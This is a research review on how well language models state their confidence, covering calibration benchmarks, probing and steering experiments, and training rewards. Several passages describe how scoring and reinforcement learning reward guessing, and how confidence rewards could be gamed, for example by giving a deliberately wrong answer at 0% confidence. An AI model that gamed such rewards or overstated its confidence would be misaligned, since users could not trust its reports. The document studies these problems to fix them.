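*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning versions of the same models. It used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of factual questions and four of harder multiple-choice questions. The factual questions test whether reasoning itself improves stated confidence, because it does little to improve the answers to them. The models chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

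The two GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai make a good test case:

| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning), TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning), NonambigQA | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |

On the second set, the reasoning model got fewer answers right but still had the lower calibration error, so it must have stated less confidence. This result is much stronger evidence than the Qwen3 figures on MMLU-Pro. On TriviaQA, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels, while a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 used a wider range, although it seldom went below 55%.

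Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is a little doubtful because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main tables, which looks like a copying error. However, the result doesn't depend on those two models, and it held under several changes of prompt.

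In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned, but a number that drops when the model's answer isn't listed is still useful to a user. Poor discrimination on the most difficult material is a harder problem. No model had an AUROC above 0.6 on the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test.

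The researchers also cut traces off at different points and had the model give its answer and confidence at each one. When asked who founded Athenian democracy, one reasoning model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose after the trace mentioned another of his reforms, fell after Pericles came up as an alternative and rose again after Pericles was ruled out. Averaged over many questions, calibration improved steadily over the course of reasoning models' traces, but not over the course of non-reasoning models' working. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed the parts of the traces that explored alternatives or reconsidered earlier steps.

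Reasoning also changes how stated confidence compares with token probability. Kim and Kang found that which measure does better depends on the prompt, but they tested no reasoning models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence had a higher AUROC than corrected token probability in four of seven reasoning models, while corrected token probability did better in non-reasoning models. The paper suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its reasoning trace, so the probability of the final answer token misses most of it. Tao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They measured token probability over the whole reply, and it had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in six of eight Qwen3 models in reasoning mode.

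### Humanity's Last Exam

All these tests use questions that good models mostly get right. Models were scoring above 90% on popular tests by the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) described Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. This test, first released in early 2025, has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, asks each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and uses OpenAI's o3-mini to mark the answers.

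In the first results, every model got less than 10% of the questions right and had a root-mean-square calibration error above 80 percentage points. The models stated around 90% confidence on questions they almost always got wrong.

The organizers' method of choosing questions made this worse. A question could enter the exam only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed. This filter selects questions that models get wrong, including many that they get wrong confidently, so the early errors are weak evidence of how overconfident the models were on ordinary questions. Faulty answer keys also add to the measured error, because they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of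 the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated this finding.

Scores have since climbed. In January 2026, an article from the University of Sydney (2026) gave the best accuracy as 38.3%. The top entry on the current leaderboard has 54.8%:

| Leaderboard entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8 | 39 | 94 |
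| Second place | 46.5 | 20 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 | 54 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |

The sum of accuracy and calibration error again gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For the four OpenAI models whose average confidence Scale AI has published, the estimate is within about three points of the true figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-placed model have nearly the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 51 and 20. Gemini must have stated well over 90% confidence on average, and the other model about two thirds at most. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine calibration on this exam, and some developers have evidently produced models that state much lower confidence on hard questions.

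In the 80-model study, the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode had an almost perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025. A later version of that model scored 15.4% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, with a calibration error of 78%. Average confidence was probably about 90% on both tests. A user who had seen only the first result would have wrongly trusted the model's stated confidence on hard questions.

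Newer models score higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions. A model with that accuracy that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 10 percentage points.

### Would random numbers do as well?

OpenAI's o3 stood out in April 2025 because its calibration error was 34, compared with 83 for its predecessor, o1. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether o3's stated confidence tracked its mistakes better than o1's did. They kept each model's answers but replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100.

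| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Error with its own confidence | Error with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

Random numbers gave a much lower error than the stated confidence of three of the models and came within two points of o3's, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did well because they average 50, which is much closer to the models' accuracy than 93 or 96. o3's confidence values were spread almost evenly over the scale, much like the random ones. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence and saw no strong relationship. o3's low error therefore came from stating lower numbers and is not evidence that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

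The same comparison is possible for the current leaders. If confidence is random and evenly spread, and a share *a* of the answers are right, then on average

squared error = (a − ½)² + 1/12

For the top two entries, the formula gives random confidence an error of about 29. Han and colleagues' errors for random confidence are four to six points below the formula's, so the actual figure may be closer to 24. The second-placed model, with an error of 20, does better than random confidence, while the top model, with 39, does worse. An error of 20 still doesn't prove that the second model can pick out its mistakes. The leaderboard would also need to publish AUROC to show whether it can.

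Han and colleagues then tried an easy test, GSM8K, on which all four models got about 96% or 97% right. On this test, o3 was underconfident. It stated 84% on average and had an error of 24, while o1 stated 100% almost every time and had an error of 4. When the researchers also asked for a reason for the confidence score, o3's average rose to 90% and its error fell to 9, even though it didn't give one. Most of its scores below 50% disappeared, and its accuracy stayed the same.

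The models' average confidence was lower on the hard set than on the easy one. It fell from 84% to 55% for o3 and from 99% to 77% for o4-mini, but only from 100% to 93% for o1, even though o1's accuracy dropped by 88 points. At least for the two newer models, stated confidence therefore helped distinguish the easy set from the hard one, even where it was little guide to whether a single answer was correct.

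### Chatbots in daily use

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use than tests built on exam questions and numerical confidence ratings, since people rarely ask chatbots for either. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether replies were accurate, up to date, consistent from day to day, balanced on civic questions, and transparent, which included expressing uncertainty and naming good sources.

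Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation about the sensitive topics. The failures were often the kind that a confidence score is meant to catch. Chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

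Twenty-two questions are far too few for a calibration curve, and Full Fact wasn't trying to draw one. But repeating the questions daily is similar to sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, with the samples spread over weeks. It can reveal changes that someone who asks only on Sunday would miss, because they see one confident answer and have no way of knowing that Monday's will be different.

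### What developers publish

Nearly all the figures above come from people outside the companies that sell the models, or from partners such as Scale AI. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine of the model reports they reviewed, and those nine cover both closed models and open ones such as DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3 and OLMo 3. The exception was the GPT-4 report, which documented how training on human preferences affected calibration. Their review predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show what developers disclose about the models people use now.

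Developers could report calibration with little extra work. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, most benchmarks in these reports already mark every answer right or wrong, so a developer only has to add a confidence value. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and leaderboards to add a column for it. Scale Labs already lists calibration for 53 of its 55 entries. Publishing the Brier score and AUROC too would make such a column harder to game.

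## Experiments on what stated confidence reflects inside the model

In 2026 several research groups investigated whether a model's stated confidence reflects an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, the probability of the answer's words, or something else. Tests on question sets don't reveal this, so some groups examined the numbers inside a model, and others changed the text a model sees before it rates an answer.

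### Reading and changing a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which later layers and later tokens can use. A **linear probe** predicts something, such as whether the answer is right, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers fit the weights on some questions and test them on others. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

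A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. **Steering** tests for use by changing the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + α × v

Researchers can change a model's activations by adding αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the change. They often compute v by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones. If adding αv raises the model's stated confidence, activations in that direction influence what it reports.

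Both techniques need direct access to the model. Three studies from 2026 applied them to stated confidence in open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, so their findings about activations may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### When a model forms its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses. The first is that a model computes its confidence only when asked, from the question and the answer. The second is that it evaluates the answer while writing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

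The main experiment used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. The prompt contained a trivia question and the answer Gemma had given earlier, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence:". The model's activations at any point in the prompt depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break can't reflect the request that follows. If those activations control the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before the request.

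Steering at the line break raised and lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but in the later layers 30 to 35, as expected if the information travels from the line break to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

The researchers then replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Doing the same one token later recovered none. They also copied line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated answer, and vice versa. Copying between answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the line break must hold information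 about confidence as well as the answer's content.

Finally, the researchers blocked some tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from drawing on an irrelevant token. Blocking it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%. With the longer prompt, blocking every later token from drawing on the answer changed 70% of ratings, but only 40% if the line break could still draw on it.

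This is good evidence that the model evaluates its answer before anyone asks for a rating. But the remaining 40% suggests that tokens after the line break, which are part of the request, also take information from the answer. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant route and accept that there may be others. It is also unclear whether the model evaluates an answer while writing it. Gemma was reading back an answer, after an opening line that introduced a question and Gemma's earlier answer to it, and that line may itself have prompted an evaluation.

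Most of the stored information is something other than token probability. The researchers summarized the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The ratings were somewhat inconsistent. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other. Although token probability and stated confidence overlapped little, they were about equally good at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71.

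Most of these results also held for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion. In Magistral, however, erasing the activations at the line break left the ratings intact. Probes found information about confidence throughout its reasoning trace, with more toward the end, so the model could apparently get that information from other positions in the trace. This fits the finding by Yoon and colleagues that a reasoning model's stated confidence rises and falls as it considers and rejects alternatives in its trace.

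### Ratings and the later decision to answer or abstain

A model that evaluates its answer could be estimating whether the answer is right, or settling whether to stand by it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran, this time as sole author, tried to tell these apart with three separate requests:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question by writing only the number of an option.
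2. It sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on ten levels or from 0 to 100.
3. It sees the question and its answer again, without the rating, and chooses between giving the answer to a user and abstaining.

The first two requests contain no hint of the third. In the third, the model is warned that some questions have no correct option and advised to abstain if in doubt.

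Kumaran tested four models without reasoning: Gemma 3, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), GPT-4o and Qwen3 (235 billion parameters). They answered up to 2,000 four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and 500 ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran also recorded the probability of the chosen option, after a correction fitted on other questions. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and for separating answers the model later gave from those it withheld. Stated confidence here is the rating on ten levels.

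| Model and question set | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, decision | Token probability, correctness | Token probability, decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
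| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Across both rating formats, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. In every row, stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted correctness. This gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and 0.02 for token probability.

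The two measures predicted the model's decision about equally well, with averages of 0.74 and 0.73. They differed mainly in predicting correctness, which stated confidence did poorly, averaging 0.59 compared with about 0.70 for token probability. Once token probability was known, stated confidence added almost nothing to a prediction of correctness.

The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of four question sets and four reasoning models, one of them Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 0.16. When the third request omitted the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the factual questions instead of 72%, but its ratings still predicted the decision better than correctness. This behavioral result doesn't depend on small open models.

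Ghosh and colleagues found almost no link between stated confidence and the decision to answer in small Qwen2.5 models, probably because those models' ratings hardly varied. Gemma 4's ratings also hardly varied here when it rated its answers to the MMLU-Pro questions from 0 to 100. It stated 100 in 98.6% of valid replies, and its ratings predicted neither correctness nor the decision to answer.

### Could the decision be a threshold on a noisy estimate?

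A simpler explanation for the gap is that the rating is just an imperfect estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states its estimated chance of being right as its rating, and gives its answer whenever that estimate is above 70%. The rating then perfectly predicts whether the model answers, but it predicts correctness much less well, because correctness also depends on facts the model doesn't have.

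Kumaran acknowledges this and sets out two accounts:

- **Threshold account:** rating = truth signal + noise, and the model gives the answer if the rating is above a cutoff.
- **Commitment account:** rating = truth signal + readiness to commit, and the model gives the answer if the rating is above a cutoff. The readiness is unrelated to correctness.

To choose between the threshold and commitment accounts, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the truth signal, fitted a straight line to predict the rating from it, and subtracted the prediction from the rating to get a residual. Kumaran argues that under the threshold account the residual is noise and should predict nothing, while under the commitment account it should predict the decision but not correctness. For ten-level ratings, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness and 0.64 for the decision, which matches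 the commitment account.

But this analysis doesn't exclude the threshold account as stated. In both accounts the model compares the whole rating with the cutoff, including whatever was added to the truth signal. If noise lifts a rating above the cutoff, the model gives the answer, so the noise helps predict the decision. How well it does so can be calculated. If the truth signal and the noise follow normal distributions and the cutoff is in the middle, the AUROC of the noise for the decision is

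½ + (2/π) × arcsin(ρ/√2)

where ρ is the correlation between the noise and the rating. When the noise varies as much as the truth signal, ρ is 1/√2 and the AUROC is 0.83, well above the observed 0.64. The two accounts are the same equation with different names for the second term.

Kumaran also notes that the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5 in several cases, and treats this as further evidence against the threshold account. But tied ratings can also push the AUROC below 0.5. Among answers with the same rating, subtracting a line that rises with token probability leaves the least probable answers with the highest residuals. In the extreme case, Gemma 4 almost always gave a rating of 100. Its residual had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the 0.2 or so that would result from reversing the ranking by token probability, which had an AUROC of about 0.8.

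The analysis is evidence against a narrower version, in which the model decides on the truth signal alone and noise enters only when it writes the rating. In that case the residual wouldn't predict the decision. So ratings and decisions seem to share something that token probability misses and that doesn't help identify right answers. This shared factor could be a separate readiness to commit or the model's mistaken belief that the answer is right, and the rating misleads users in either case.

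At the token right after Gemma 4's answer, before the request to decide, one probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01). These results don't settle the matter, because some difference of this kind is likely under any account. The model computes its decision from nearly the same text, whereas correctness depends on the outside world. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appears once the model has answered. This agrees with the earlier finding that Gemma 3 evaluates an answer before being asked for a rating.

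Steering gave more direct evidence of a link. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed the part it shared with token probability, and applied the rest during the decision to answer or abstain. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing toward high confidence had a smaller effect. The test wasn't practical in Gemma 3, where the directions for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine similarity of about 0.80. The evidence that the two can be separated therefore comes from a single model with 31 billion parameters.

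### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence as a number. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted every problem 50 times to measure its accuracy on that problem. In a separate prompt, it rated its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

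Most of the detailed analysis covers one of these models, the base version of Qwen2.5. A probe on activations from before the model began to answer explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and another probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

A cosine similarity near zero is weak evidence of separation on its own, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and found that the activations still predicted stated confidence almost as well, keeping 96% to 99% of the explained variance. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the predictions of accuracy kept 72% to 96% of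 the explained variance. So the two kinds of information are largely separate in this model, though the degree of separation depends on the method. The cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the researchers defined the directions by comparing average activations for high and low values.

Miao and Ungar then used a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution together. The cosine similarity was now negative in every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and conclude that solving a problem disrupts the rating. This conclusion is doubtful because their prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could affect the rating. They measured the effect of requesting both tasks at once, in a single base model, and their evidence is the angle between directions rather than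 calibration errors under the two prompts. Their result therefore doesn't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, whose reasoning models wrote their traces first and stated better-calibrated confidence afterwards.

On mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, and strong steering could lower it to 23% or raise it to 99%. Qwen2.5's ratings on TruthfulQA moved much less, from 53% to 64%. Miao and Ungar had found the steering direction by comparing high and low ratings of the same question across eleven versions of the prompt, most of which urged caution to varying degrees. Only the instructions differed between those ratings, so the direction may represent obedience to a request for caution as much as confidence.

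The final experiment combined the two techniques. For each problem, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and steering pushed the stated confidence toward that estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the expected calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. The improvement comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model report the probe's estimate. A developer who can run the probe could instead show users its estimate directly.

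### The same answer as the model's own or the user's

A simpler experiment changes only the conversation. Chat models receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. They did this for all four options of each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong options that it might never have chosen.

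All six open models tested, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, were more confident on average when the answer was presented as their own. GPT-5.2 was too, which makes this one of the few such findings to include a recent commercial model.

| Way of measuring confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
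| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven levels from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied widely. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in the largest Llama model and 35.4 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The open models also showed the effect on arithmetic problems, questions about popular misconceptions and MMLU questions without options. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

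Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answer. But the user's message listed an answer without endorsing it, so the model had little to agree with.

They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for a rating, since this lowered the average expected calibration error by 0.098 to 0.261, depending on how they measured confidence. But the ratings were so high that almost anything that lowered them would reduce this error, whether or not it helped to separate right options from wrong ones. Only one of a question's four options is right, so the ratings for the four should add up to 100%. The ratings added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

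Testing all four options may also explain a conflict with earlier results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions stated less well calibrated percentages than their base versions, while Tao and colleagues had found the opposite for Qwen3. Tao and colleagues asked for confidence only in the answer the model had chosen. A model that gives every option too high a percentage will be poorly calibrated across all four, because three are wrong, but it can still look well calibrated on its own choices if most of them are right.

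## Attempts to make stated confidence more accurate

Researchers have tried to make stated confidence more accurate by training models differently, changing the prompt, and correcting the numbers afterwards. Nearly all of these methods reduce calibration error, but in an overconfident model, lowering every stated confidence is enough to do that. It is harder to improve discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The better training methods improve both, though by less on unfamiliar questions.

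### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* score answers this way. A model with a chance p of being right scores p points on average by answering and none by passing, so to maximize its score it should always answer, however small p is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

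A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering pays only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

An examiner sets the threshold at t by deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The paper proposes adding such penalties to established benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question's instructions.

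Training creates the same incentive. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, but the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. Average confidence, roughly estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

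### Training the confidence tokens

A language model writes its confidence as a token, so training can't apply a proper scoring rule to it directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, solved this by applying the Brier score to every number the model might have written. When the model is about to state its confidence, their method reads the probability qᵢ of each whole number i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

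loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 70% and "50" a probability of 30%. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64 if the answer is wrong and 0.08 if it is right. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce this loss. If the chance of being right is p, the average loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the number closest to p. Training requires only that each answer be marked right or wrong, so nobody has to supply a correct confidence value.

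Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four question sets not used in the training, which cover arithmetic, trivia, multi-step reasoning and popular misconceptions. The table gives values before and after training, averaged over those four sets.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
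|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral (8 billion) | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

All three models got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, including on unfamiliar questions, although an AUROC of about 0.66 is still modest. The clear exception was Ministral on StrategyQA, the multi-step reasoning set. Its ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.182 but its AUROC stayed at about 0.51, so the model had only become less confident overall. When it had to answer "high", "medium" or "low" instead, its AUROC on StrategyQA was exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model used the same word every time.

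A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers rated them slightly more accurately than GPT-4o itself did, with an average AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.595. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the question and the answer. Some of the other models' improvement from this training may likewise come from recognizing hard questions.

### Adding confidence to the reward

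Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = y − (q − y)²

One training reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A model that states its true chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its chance honestly.

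The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would still encourage this in some cases even when combined with the reward for correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0.

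Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. They compared training with their reward to training with the usual reward, and to using a second model trained to predict from the first model's written solution whether its answer was right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six unfamiliar sets | ECE | AUROC |
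|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, rated by a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward hardly affected accuracy, and discrimination improved almost as much on unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA. Calibration transferred less well to those datasets, where the ECE of 0.21 is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting alone, which asked the model trained on correctness to analyze its uncertainty first, lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

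In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the researchers trained one version of the model on 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty, then applied reinforcement learning. Training on these examples first raised the model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar sets from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

Other groups disagree about whether the Brier term itself reduces accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 32.8% with the term and 40.0% without it. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems, and average accuracy over all five mathematics sets fell by 0.9 points. On a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*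 (2026) also found that changing the weight of the Brier term traded accuracy against calibration and did not consistently improve both. By contrast, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly higher accuracy on mathematics with the term (65.3%) than without it (64.2%).

Ma and colleagues explain the trade-off as a conflict within each training step. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, a step that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, even if the model is already overconfident. They therefore reward the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for matching a target. The target combines whether the answer was right with the share of the model's attempts at that question that were right. On the 2024 AIME, this method gave 41.6% accuracy and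 an AUROC of 0.914.

Their reward uses the absolute gap between confidence and target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. The model minimizes its average gap by always stating 85%, which is 15 points above its actual accuracy.

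### Whether the reward teaches discrimination

Wang and colleagues question how much a model learns about its mistakes from these rewards. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. They conclude that the model only switched among a few confidence values that it used often. The lack of improvement in AUROC during training is hard to reconcile with their final results, where the trained model had a higher AUROC than the untrained one on both mathematics (0.824 compared with 0.719) and other subjects (0.694 compared with 0.657). However, the trained model's confidence did adapt poorly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

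Wang and colleagues propose that models are slow to learn to state low confidence because reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model actually states. Before training, the three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of answers. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model already states it, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence is slow to learn when to do so.

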